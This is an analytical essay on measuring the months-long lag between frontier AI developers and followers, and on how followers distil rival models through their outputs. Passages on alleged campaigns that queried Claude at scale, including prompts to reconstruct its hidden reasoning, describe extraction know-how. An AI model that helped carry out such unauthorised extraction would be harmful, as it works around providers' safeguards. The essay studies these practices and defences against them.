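# Distillation, imitation and what short lags between AI developers show

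## What does it mean to be months behind?

Since 2023, the most capable general-purpose AI models have come from a small number of American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, release models that perform about as well as the leaders' models did some time earlier, and commentators usually state this lag in months. A model is "six months behind" if it does roughly as well on tests as the best model of six months ago. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, until Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 suggested that the lead had shrunk.

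Counts of this kind measure the time between public releases. Developers have their models for some time before releasing them, so a company first had the capability earlier than the release date.

### Release dates and internal dates

The *leader* for a given capability is the developer that reaches it first, and a *follower* is one that reaches it later. The same company can lead in coding and follow in mathematics. The *public frontier* is the set of most capable models that outsiders can use at a given date. The *internal frontier* is the set of most capable models that exist inside any developer at that date, released or not. The *holding period* is the time between when a model reaches a capability inside a company and when the company releases the model. During that time, the company may test the model for safety, make it cheaper to run, or simply wait.

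We can use these terms to separate two lags. The *measured lag* runs from the leader's release of a capability to the follower's release of a model that matches it. The *true lag* runs from the day the leader first has the capability internally to the day the follower does. The dates below are invented.

| Date | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The leader's new model reaches the capability inside the company | True lag starts |
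| 1 May | The leader releases the model after a holding period of four months | Measured lag starts |
| 1 September | The follower's model reaches the capability inside the company | True lag ends at eight months |
| 1 October | The follower releases its model after a holding period of one month | Measured lag ends at five months |

An outsider sees only the May and October release dates and reports a lag of five months. The true lag is eight months, because the leader held its model three months longer than the follower did before releasing it. From January to May, the capability was part of only the internal frontier, and nobody outside the company could have charted it.

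Real holding periods rarely become public, but one can be roughly estimated for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Citing Anthropic's documentation, the analyst scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the company's staff could use the model from 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched it six weeks later, on 7 April. The actual holding period is uncertain because the February version may not have been the one that launched, and Anthropic had presumably finished training it somewhat before staff got access.

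### Turning scores into months

An analyst needs a common scale to say that one model matches another. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) works poorly because strong models soon get nearly everything right and weak ones get nearly everything wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

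The statistics behind it come from item response theory, which psychologists developed for school examinations. The chance that a pupil answers a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. In the simplest version, model *i* with capability θᵢ solves task *j* of difficulty δⱼ with probability

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If capability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The ECI applies this idea to whole benchmarks. As scaling01 explains, it gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, because some tests separate models of similar strength much more sharply than others. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the observed scores. Models can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of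 June 2024 set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 at 150.

Kimi K3, for example, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's data as of 1 September. The first record-setting model to score at least that high was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, at 158.6. GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored slightly lower than Kimi K3, at 156.2. The gap between the releases of GPT-5.4 Pro and Kimi K3 is 133 days, or 4.4 months.

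The best score rises in jumps as new models come out, so the lag depends partly on which model we count from. Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last record-holder to score below Kimi K3, would give 5.3 months. scaling01 used a lower preliminary score and got the same range of 4.4 to 5.3 months, but prefers to draw a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines, which gives 6.1 months.

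Epoch AI averages the daily gap between China and the United States. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and counts the time since the last date on which the best American model was no better (scores within one point count as equal). The gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, then drops. With the September scores, this method gives a gap of 7.1 months on 15 July 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was the best Chinese model, and 4.4 months on 16 July. A daily average will therefore be longer than the measured lag taken on release days, and a headline written the morning after a follower's launch will report the gap at its smallest.

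### The published estimates

By this method, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. When Epoch AI published the figure, no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In later scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 surpassed it in January 2026, after nine months.

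A related estimate measures how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones, which customers can reach only through the developer's service. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones closed, so this comparison largely overlaps with one between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and at four months, or 8 ECI points, for 1 January to 28 May 2026.

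The four-month figure does not show that the lag has fallen from seven months, because it uses a generous test of catching up. An open model passes if it beats the older closed one in at least 5 percent of statistical resamplings of the benchmark data. If the open model's central score has to be strictly higher, the average lag becomes six months. The public frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so as a rough check, 8 points are worth nearly seven months.

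Later updates from the group cover narrower fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (update of 23 September 2026) and six to seven months in cybersecurity (update of 16 October 2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the cybersecurity figure. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cyber version of the index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

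Government testers give similar estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. The British AI Security Institute tested only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but its estimate of the gap for GLM-5.2 is no larger than some of Epoch AI's.

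Some "gaps" reported in the news are differences in performance rather than time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), for example, cites a 2.7 percent performance gap from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Converting that figure into months requires knowing how quickly the scores rise.

### Where scores mislead

Estimates of the lag are imprecise. The 90 percent interval around Kimi K3's ECI runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and at 14 points a year those five points amount to more than four months, about as much as the lag itself. Limited testing adds to the uncertainty. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases the model's overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, while the American models it is compared with had taken a broader range of tests.

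The choice of tests can affect the estimated lag more than statistical noise does. Artificial Analysis runs its own index, and its *Kimi K3* (2026) rates the model as comparable to GPT-5.5 and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which was released seven weeks before Kimi K3. scaling01 calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index, a third or less of the ECI figure for the same model. Agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong, make up more than half of the index's weight.

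Developers also tune their models to the tests they expect to face. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old. On CAISI's suite, which the agency fixed before it saw results and which includes non-public tests, it matched models about eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, they scored 44 and 60. Epoch AI likewise warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers optimise harder for the public ones, and that its estimate of the lag may therefore be too short. As with pupils coached for an exam, some of the gain in imitative releases seems to be real and some seems to disappear when the test changes.

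Even with perfect tests, the usual lag only measures how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. Policymakers more often want to know how long the follower will take to reach where the leaders are now. The two figures match if both sides advance at the same steady rate, but differ when the leaders speed up. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, well above Kimi K3, and extended the trends of the two fastest-rising Chinese developers to estimate when they would reach that score. The central estimates were 8.6 and 8.8 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5, compared with a backward-looking lag of about five. These estimates extrapolate from few data points and could be well off, but a backward-looking lag is still not a forecast. AISI gives a similar caution about its own figures, which do not predict whether open models will repeat the large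 jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

### Could the follower have got there alone?

Even if the tests were perfect and every holding period were known, a short lag would not show how the follower got so close. It may have done its own research. It may also have used *distillation*, which in the broad current sense means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Or it may have relied on *imitation of techniques*, which means rebuilding a rival's method from papers, the behaviour of its products, open weights, or just the knowledge that the method works.

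In the invented timeline, one follower might have started its own project long before and finished it on 1 September, knowing nothing of the leader's work. Another might have started on 1 May, when it could first query the leader's model. The measured lag is five months in both cases. If the leader had kept its model private until December, only the independent follower would still have finished in September.

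Outsiders have drawn quite different conclusions about Kimi K3 from much the same scores. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* presents the model as the work of a laboratory that scaled up known methods well, with far fewer resources than its American rivals. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* holds that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the model but is far from a full explanation of it. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that wants stronger protection against distillation, concedes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that benchmark data alone cannot separate a follower's own progress from what it gained by distilling.

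The distinction matters because people use short lags to forecast who will hold power over AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) interprets the shrinking gap as a sign that capability no longer clearly sets the top developers apart. One commentator in NDTV's *Chinese AI Innovations Like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* expects the gap between open and closed models to vanish soon, and another takes its narrowing to mean that breakthroughs now spread quickly across the industry. Such readings can easily lead to the conclusion that no single company or country will pull far ahead. That conclusion has some support if followers can make the same advances unaided. But if they need to learn from the leader's released models, the balance will last only as long as the leader keeps releasing them.

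## What does a short lag show if followers depend on releases?

Simple algebra relates release dates to internal dates and shows why it matters whether the follower needed the leader's release to catch up.

Count time in months from the day the leader first has some capability internally. The leader holds the model for *h* months and then releases it. The follower first has the same capability internally at month *D*, which is the true lag, and releases its own model after a holding period of *k* months, at month D + k. The measured lag *M* is the time between the two releases:

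M = (D + k) − h,

which we can rearrange as

D = M + h − k.

This calculation only adds and subtracts dates, so it holds whether the follower worked alone or copied everything. As in the earlier timeline, the measured lag understates the true lag whenever the leader holds its model longer than the follower does. scaling01 suggests that American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, which could add about a month to the gap. If h is a month longer than k, Kimi K3's measured lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months becomes a true lag of 5.4 to 6.3 months.

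### When the leader waits longer

Dependence comes in once h changes. An independent follower reaches the capability on a date that its own research determines, so D stays the same whatever the leader does with its model. The measured lag is then

M = D − h + k,

and every extra month of holding takes a month off it. The follower has not sped up. The leader has merely started the public clock later.

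A fully dependent follower cannot begin until the leader releases. It then needs a response time of *r* months to collect outputs or rebuild a technique and to train a matching model. It has the capability at month h + r and releases it at month h + r + k, so

D = r + h and M = r + k.

The lag that outsiders measure doesn't include the time the leader holds a model before releasing it. If the leader waits another month, the true lag grows by a month but the measured lag stays the same.

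Suppose the measured lag M is 4 months, the leader holds its model for h = 3 months before release, and the follower holds its own for k = 1 month. The measured lag is about what Epoch AI reports for open-weight models since January 2026, and the two holding periods are invented. The true lag is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months whether or not the follower depends on the leader's release, and a follower that does depend on it must have a response time of 6 − 3 = 3 months. Now suppose the leader holds an equally difficult advance for nine months instead of three.

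The independent follower has the capability at month 6, as before, and releases it at month 7, two months ahead of the leader. The measured lag is −2 months, and newspapers would report that the follower had taken the lead, although the leader had the capability six months earlier. The dependent follower has to wait for the leader's release at month 9, so it has the capability at month 12 and releases it at month 13. Its measured lag is still four months, although its true lag has doubled to 12 months.

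| Follower | M if h = 3 | D if h = 3 | M if h = 9 | D if h = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 6 | −2 | 6 |
| Half dependent | 4 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Fully dependent | 4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |

Some policy proposals tacitly assume that the follower depends on the leader's releases. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, proposes giving the Pentagon exclusive access to breakthrough models for a period before their public release, partly to counteract what Chinese developers gain from distillation. Six more months of exclusive access would lengthen the military's lead by six months if the rival were fully dependent on releases, but would add nothing if the rival were independent, since it would reach the same capability at month 6 anyway.

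### The half-dependent follower

The middle row of the table averages the other two. Let *w* be the follower's dependence on releases, from 0 (fully independent) to 1 (fully dependent). Under this averaging rule, each extra month of holding adds *w* months to the true lag and subtracts 1 − *w* months from the measured lag. With *w* = ½, six extra months give D = 9 and M = 1.

Real followers may not obey this rule, and the result is a little odd. The half-dependent follower has the capability at month 9, the day the leader releases it, so the follower cannot have learned anything from that release.

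The same numbers can come from a more plausible process, in which a follower starts work at month 0 and would need nine months alone, but works twice as fast once it can use the leader's model. If the leader releases at month 3, the follower has six months of work left, does it in three, and finishes at month 6. If the leader releases at month 9, the follower finishes at month 9 without help. More generally, if a release multiplies the follower's speed by *s*, each extra month the leader holds the model back adds 1 − 1/s months to the true lag.

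The two rules give different results if the leader holds for even longer. When h is 12 months, averaging gives a true lag of 10.5 months and a measured lag of −0.5 months. The follower in the second story still finishes by month 9, so its true lag stays at nine months and its measured lag falls to −2 months. Once the follower can get there unaided, the leader gains nothing more by waiting. The half-dependent case therefore illustrates what lies between the extremes, and we should not use it to forecast a particular company's progress.

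*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models partial dependence differently. Its follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that diffuses from the leader. There is no holding period, so knowledge starts to spread as soon as the leader has it.

### What would tell the cases apart?

One measured lag cannot show whether a follower depends on the leader's releases. If the leader holds its model for three months, every follower in the table releases its model on the same day and has the same true lag. A long series of lags cannot show it either if the leader always holds its models for three months, because the independent and the dependent follower will both keep trailing by four months.

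If we knew the holding period h for a number of releases, and it varied between them, we could plot the measured lag against it. The line would fall by one month for each month of holding if the follower were independent, and would be flat if it were fully dependent. A slope in between would give a rough value for w. However, companies seldom disclose their holding periods, and the follower's own research may speed up or slow down in the meantime, which would move the line for reasons unrelated to releases.

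A less demanding test uses the shortest lags. A fully dependent follower cannot release sooner than r + k after the leader. A follower that matches a new capability within days, or has it first, did not get that capability from the leader's release, though it may have learned from an older model or a leak.

Matching the best public model is weaker evidence of a follower's independence than overtaking it. Suppose a dependent follower always takes four months to match a release, and the leader, which used to release a better model every three months, now waits nine. From the fourth month to the ninth, the follower's model is as good as any available to the public. The measured lag is still four months, but a comparison of the best public models during that period would show no gap. scaling01 thinks something like this made Kimi K3 look so close in July 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic were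 probably holding back their most capable models over legal uncertainty about releasing them. If those models had been out, scaling01 argues, nobody would have talked about catching up. An independent follower would also draw level, but if the wait were long enough, it would then overtake the leader's public model.

### Does a steady lag prove dependence?

If response times do not change much, a fully dependent follower will stay about r + k months behind. Mahmood (2026) argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that the best Chinese models have trailed consistently by a few months since early 2025, and that a cycle running from distillation to release explains this regularity better than independent innovation does. He wrote the brief for the America First Policy Institute, which wants the American government to act against distillation.

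The argument has some merit, because discoveries come at irregular times and a laboratory working in isolation would have no particular reason to speed up a few months after its rival did. But the premise that the lag is constant is doubtful. Epoch AI puts the range of the Chinese lag since 2023 at four to 14 months, though Mahmood's claim covers only the later part of that period. Even a constant lag would not show that the follower depends on releases, because an independent follower can also stay a constant distance behind.

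A difference in computing power is enough to produce a steady lag. Suppose that capability depends only on computing power, which doubles every six months on both sides, the rate that Gan assumes. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. The follower then reaches each level of computing power log₂ 3.5 ≈ 1.8 doublings, or about 11 months, after the leader, even if it never sees the leader's products. If better algorithms reached both sides at the same time, the lag would be shorter but still constant. This calculation is simplified, but Chinese laboratories do face limits on computing power, which Brookings, an American think tank, attributes to American export controls on chips and a shortage of capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three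 years, while Microsoft spent approximately $80 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025 alone.

So a steady lag near the response time is consistent with dependence but does not establish it. It would be much stronger evidence if the lag had stayed the same while the leaders' holding periods varied widely. Checking this requires the actual release dates.

### Fast absorption and research ability

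For a fully dependent follower, the measured lag is the sum of r and k. It does not depend on how long the leader took to make the advance or how long the follower would have taken alone. If a leader spends three years on a method, the holding period is one month, and a follower then rebuilds the method in three months, the measured lag is four months. It would still be four months if the leader had spent only half a year. A short lag therefore shows that such a follower absorbs new work quickly, which takes real skill, but a different skill from making the discovery.

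People in the industry sometimes describe the lag in these terms. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter report on a week of conversations in Beijing in early 2026, concludes that "months behind" may quite literally mean "an access window, a procurement cycle, and a post-training schedule". (Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves.) The evidence is anecdotal, and the newsletter marks some of it as unverified.

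Getting access to a new model may take up very little of the response time. SCSP cites a report that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. If that is right, MiniMax's response time was mostly the time it took to collect enough outputs and train on them.

As r shrinks towards zero, the dependent follower's true lag shrinks towards h, and the leader is ahead only while it keeps its model private. Parrack similarly calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of the gap overnight by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying algorithmic secrets. Stolen weights would be worse for the leader than distillation, because a thief need not wait for the release. Parrack locates the real American advantage in computing power, and estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power might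 make research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. A follower that can copy could be that much slower at research and still have a measured lag of a few months.

### Partial and uneven dependence

Real followers combine borrowing with their own work, and this is the most serious objection to drawing conclusions from the fully dependent case. AI Proem itself warns against reducing the catch-up to copying. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier base model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and Z.ai built its own system to speed up reinforcement learning for GLM-5. Even *America First*, a newsletter essay that says Kimi K3 definitely borrows from American models, credits Chinese laboratories with pioneering techniques that American laboratories now use.

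Copying also takes resources. Epoch AI notes that several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, some using several times less computing power for training. But it doubts that such spillovers are large enough to make up for the leaders' greater resources. The value of r depends on the follower, and one with few chips or little experience will take longer to respond to the same release.

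Followers can get some things from leaders without waiting for a release. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the capabilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes distillation and the help that American models give to researchers, as well as smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning employees. Distillation and the use of a model as a research assistant normally have to wait for a release, but smuggled chips do not, and a returning employee can bring home a method that the leader has not yet used in any product. A follower might therefore depend heavily on the leader and still have a low w.

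In one example from AI Proem, a leading laboratory allegedly pays about $10 million for a set of labelled training examples, which the vendor may not resell for one or two months. Chinese developers then buy part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. If this is true, they can start using the data once the exclusivity ends, and the leader would not delay them by keeping its finished model private for another six months.

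The algebra covers all this if each capability has its own w and r. For example, a follower might depend fully on releases for using software tools and not at all for mathematics. With the numbers from the table, when the leader lengthens its holding period from three months to nine, this follower's measured lag stays at four months for tools and falls to −2 months for mathematics. An index that weighted the two equally might put the follower about one month behind, the same result as for a half-dependent follower, although it is not one month behind in either capability.

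Catch-up seems uneven across skills. AI Proem expects it to be fastest for skills that respond well to post-training data, such as tool use and following instructions, and slower where a follower would need advances in the earlier and larger stage of training. The early results for Kimi K3 that scaling01 collected differ widely between fields. Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released only 37 days earlier, at writing fast code for graphics chips. It still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

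To have learned the chip code from Fable 5, Moonshot would have had to collect outputs, train on them and launch a model of 2.8 trillion parameters within those 37 days. It more likely learned from older models, or through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, since a computer can check whether code runs correctly and how fast. If it used reinforcement learning, longer holding periods would not have slowed it down in this field, though they might have in others.

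## How does a developer train on a rival's outputs?

The response time *r* of a follower that distils a leader's model depends on how much work the training takes. Most of that work is ordinary. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that people largely accept the academic use as long as nobody is building a commercial competitor. But a company that distils a rival's model doesn't have the model itself, so it works from less information than the original distillation method requires.

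### Learning from probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name. They worked at Google and wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into a small one that would take little compute to run. A model that classifies pictures gives a probability to every possible label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information. For example, it might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. The small model, called the student, doesn't get this information if it sees only the correct label.

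Probabilities very close to zero have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and his colleagues softened them. A network first computes a score zᵢ for each label *i* and then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher's scores are 10 for car, 5 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 99.3, 0.7 and 0.005 percent. At *T* = 5 they are 67, 24 and 9 percent, and the student can easily learn the difference between trucks and carrots.

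The student trains to match the teacher's softened probabilities and, with a smaller weight, to give the correct label where somebody knows it. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = −(1 − λ) T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − λ log q\*.

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, q\* is the student's probability for the correct label at temperature 1, and λ is the smaller weight. The first term is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The factor T² offsets the effect of a high temperature, which would otherwise reduce that term's influence on training.

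On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for other digits.

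In a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens that could come next. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes the loss as a sum over every position *j* in a text and every token *k* in the vocabulary:

L = −Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ(k) log qⱼ(k).

In the original method of distillation, the follower needs the teacher's probability for each token in the vocabulary at each position, and the two models usually have to divide text into the same tokens. An ordinary commercial interface returns a finished answer, which contains one token per position. Lambert therefore concludes in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, that nobody can carry out this method through such an interface.

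The follower can still train on the text, with the loss

L = −Σⱼ log qⱼ(uⱼ),

where uⱼ is the token that the teacher actually wrote. Suppose the teacher gives some word a 25 percent chance of coming next. The follower can't see that figure, but if it samples often enough, the word will turn up about a quarter of the time. With enough samples, training on the text pushes the student towards the same probabilities, though each example teaches it less. This is plain supervised fine-tuning on answers that happen to come from another model. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for it than distillation.

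### From prompts to a trained student

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete recipe for this kind of training, based on more than 1,000 experiments. The teachers were open-weight reasoning models, but a developer training on a closed model's outputs would follow much the same steps.

A developer starts by collecting prompts. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. They collected 31,600 answers for each source and fine-tuned the same small model on each set to see which source improved it most. Using one or two good sources worked better than mixing 16, and keeping the questions that another model rated as hard or answered at length also helped. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that typical datasets have around a million prompts and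 that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part.

Prompts are even harder to prepare for agents, the models that carry out long tasks with tools. An agent needs an environment to work in, such as a software project with a bug and tests that show whether it has been fixed. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tried 95 ways of producing tasks. The trained student solved between 0.4 and 10.9 percent of a set of command-line problems, depending on how the tasks were produced.

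Next the developer sends the prompts to the teacher. Sampling several answers to each question is an easy way to enlarge the dataset, and Guha and colleagues sampled 16 per question. They tried several ways of discarding wrong answers, but none clearly beat keeping everything. Raoof and colleagues, however, got a better agent by discarding sessions with fewer than five turns. The finished datasets contained 1.2 million reasoning examples and 100,000 agent sessions, respectively.

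The student can learn from these examples in supervised fine-tuning or earlier, in mid-training. Mid-training is a shorter stage that follows the main pretraining and concentrates on selected data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers of the open model Olmo 3, including Lambert, put written-out reasoning into a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for later stages.

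Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains a weakness of copying, which is that the student practises only in situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it ends up in an unfamiliar situation and is likely to make another. Suppose it goes wrong with a small probability ε at each of *n* steps, and a mistake at step *t* spoils the n − t steps after it. As long as mistakes are rare, the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly εn²/2, so doubling the length of the task produces about four times as many. If the student could recover at once, the number would grow only in proportion to εn. Lambert gives a similar quadratic bound from research on imitation learning, but warns that it is only an analogy for language models.

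Developers therefore continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student makes its own attempts and an automatic check rewards the successful ones. The teacher's examples still matter as a starting point. When Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an 8-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning it first, its average score on three agent tests rose only from 2.7 to 3.6 percent. When they first fine-tuned the model on a teacher's sessions, reinforcement learning raised its score from 15.1 to 21.7 percent. But a rival's model can't generate the student's attempts for it, and according to Interconnects, generating them uses most of the computing power.

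Large developers now add further steps. Lambert and Timbers describe a pattern common in 2026, in which a company trains several specialist models, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. One general model then learns from all of them by writing an answer, for which the specialists supply their own probabilities for each token. This is close to the 2015 method, and it works because the company owns all the models. If a rival's outputs are used, they may enter only at the start of a specialist's training, several steps before the final model.

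### Grading, cleaning and writing tasks

A developer can use a rival's model to grade answers or write training tasks, as well as to supply answers for its own model to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. It accuses Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's demonstrations of tool use and coding. Anthropic adds that a distilling company may also want the rival's model to write tasks, since reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of them.

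Lambert doubts that grading by the strongest models contributes much, because the grades are unreliable and having such a model judge every attempt would cost too much. He thinks most distillation is mundane work in which developers spend many tokens having a model clean and rewrite data they already have. Interconnects notes that many different models can do that job, although one is usually the best at it. A follower that uses a teacher mainly for cleaning therefore has little reason to wait for the leader's next release.

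### Why developers hide the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out many steps before it answers. A student model trained only on the final answer, such as 42, can learn to connect that question with 42, but not how to solve the next one. If the training data includes the steps, the student can learn to imitate each of them. Lambert thinks that a reasoning model's answers are very hard to train on without the steps.

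Even the style of a model's reasoning seems to affect how well a student model learns from it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, removed the passages in which a model talks to itself and changed the order of its intermediate conclusions. A human reader would lose little, but a 32-billion-parameter student trained on the altered text scored 46.9 percent instead of 54.2 on a mathematics competition. The competition has only 30 questions, so the difference is about two questions, but scores also fell for students of various sizes and on other tests.

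Google's Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 showed their reasoning to users, and Guha and colleagues credit such models with making it possible to distill that reasoning. Google soon hid Gemini's reasoning, and Lambert thinks it probably did so for fear of distillation. Other companies show a short summary instead, which makes it harder for honest users to check an answer. A company could also show reasoning that it has deliberately made less useful for training. The experiments in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) suggest that the method matters. When the teacher model was asked to write such reasoning straight away, students trained on it stayed within 3 percent of their normal accuracy. Having the teacher reason properly first and then rewrite the result lowered their accuracy more.

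Followers can ask for the reasoning in other ways. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. An explanation written afterwards may leave out the false starts and corrections, which could be part of what a student needs. The other option is to use an open-weight teacher, since anyone who runs it can read everything it writes. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on his textbook, Lambert says that developers have turned to open models more often since the closed ones stopped showing their reasoning.

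### How much data is 16 million exchanges?

Anthropic attributes over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, or 16.4 million in total. It did not publish their length. Interconnects assumes between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens each:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens.

Lambert rounds this to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion, so the two companies together would have collected 8 to 20 times as much. MiniMax would have collected about four fifths of that. Lambert considers ten times the Olmo set a very reasonable amount to train on, and thinks data on this scale could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to less than 4 billion tokens, and he expects their effect to be negligible.

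The total depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. The OpenThoughts dataset has roughly 10 billion tokens in 1.2 million examples, or about 8,000 per example, which makes the lower figure plausible for answers with full reasoning. If Claude's reasoning stayed hidden and a typical exchange came to 1,000 tokens, the total would be only 16 billion, less than the Olmo set. Some exchanges were also used for grading or other jobs rather than as examples to copy. But Anthropic counted only the use it detected on its own models, so the companies may have collected more elsewhere.

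Even 400 billion tokens would be a small part of a full training run. Olmo 3, a modest model by current standards, was pretrained on nearly 6 trillion. A follower can use outputs on this scale in the later stages of training, but it still needs a base model.

### What sets the response time?

After a rival releases a model, a follower that already has a base model can go straight to the later stages of training. A follower without one must train it from scratch or build on someone else's open weights, as the American company Cursor did when it made its Composer 2.5 coding model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

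*Olmo 3* gives calendar times for each stage of training a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips.

| Stage | Time | Must it wait for the leader's release? |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | About 44.5 days | No |
| Mid-training | About 1.5 days | Only if it uses the new outputs |
| Training on long documents | About 1 day | Only if mid-training does |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2 days | Yes |
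| Training on preferred and rejected answers | About 2 days | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | About 5 days | Yes |
| Further reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 | 21 days | Yes |

Without the extra reinforcement learning, the whole run took about 56 days, nine of them after the base model was finished. A follower that also wanted to use the teacher's outputs in mid-training would need nearly 12 days. The extra reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1 took three more weeks, which brings the total to 30 days for a follower that already has a base model and 77 days for one that doesn't.

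Smaller models can take less time to train. In 2026, Raoof and colleagues' main reinforcement learning run took about 46 hours on 24 chips, with a model a quarter the size of Olmo 3.
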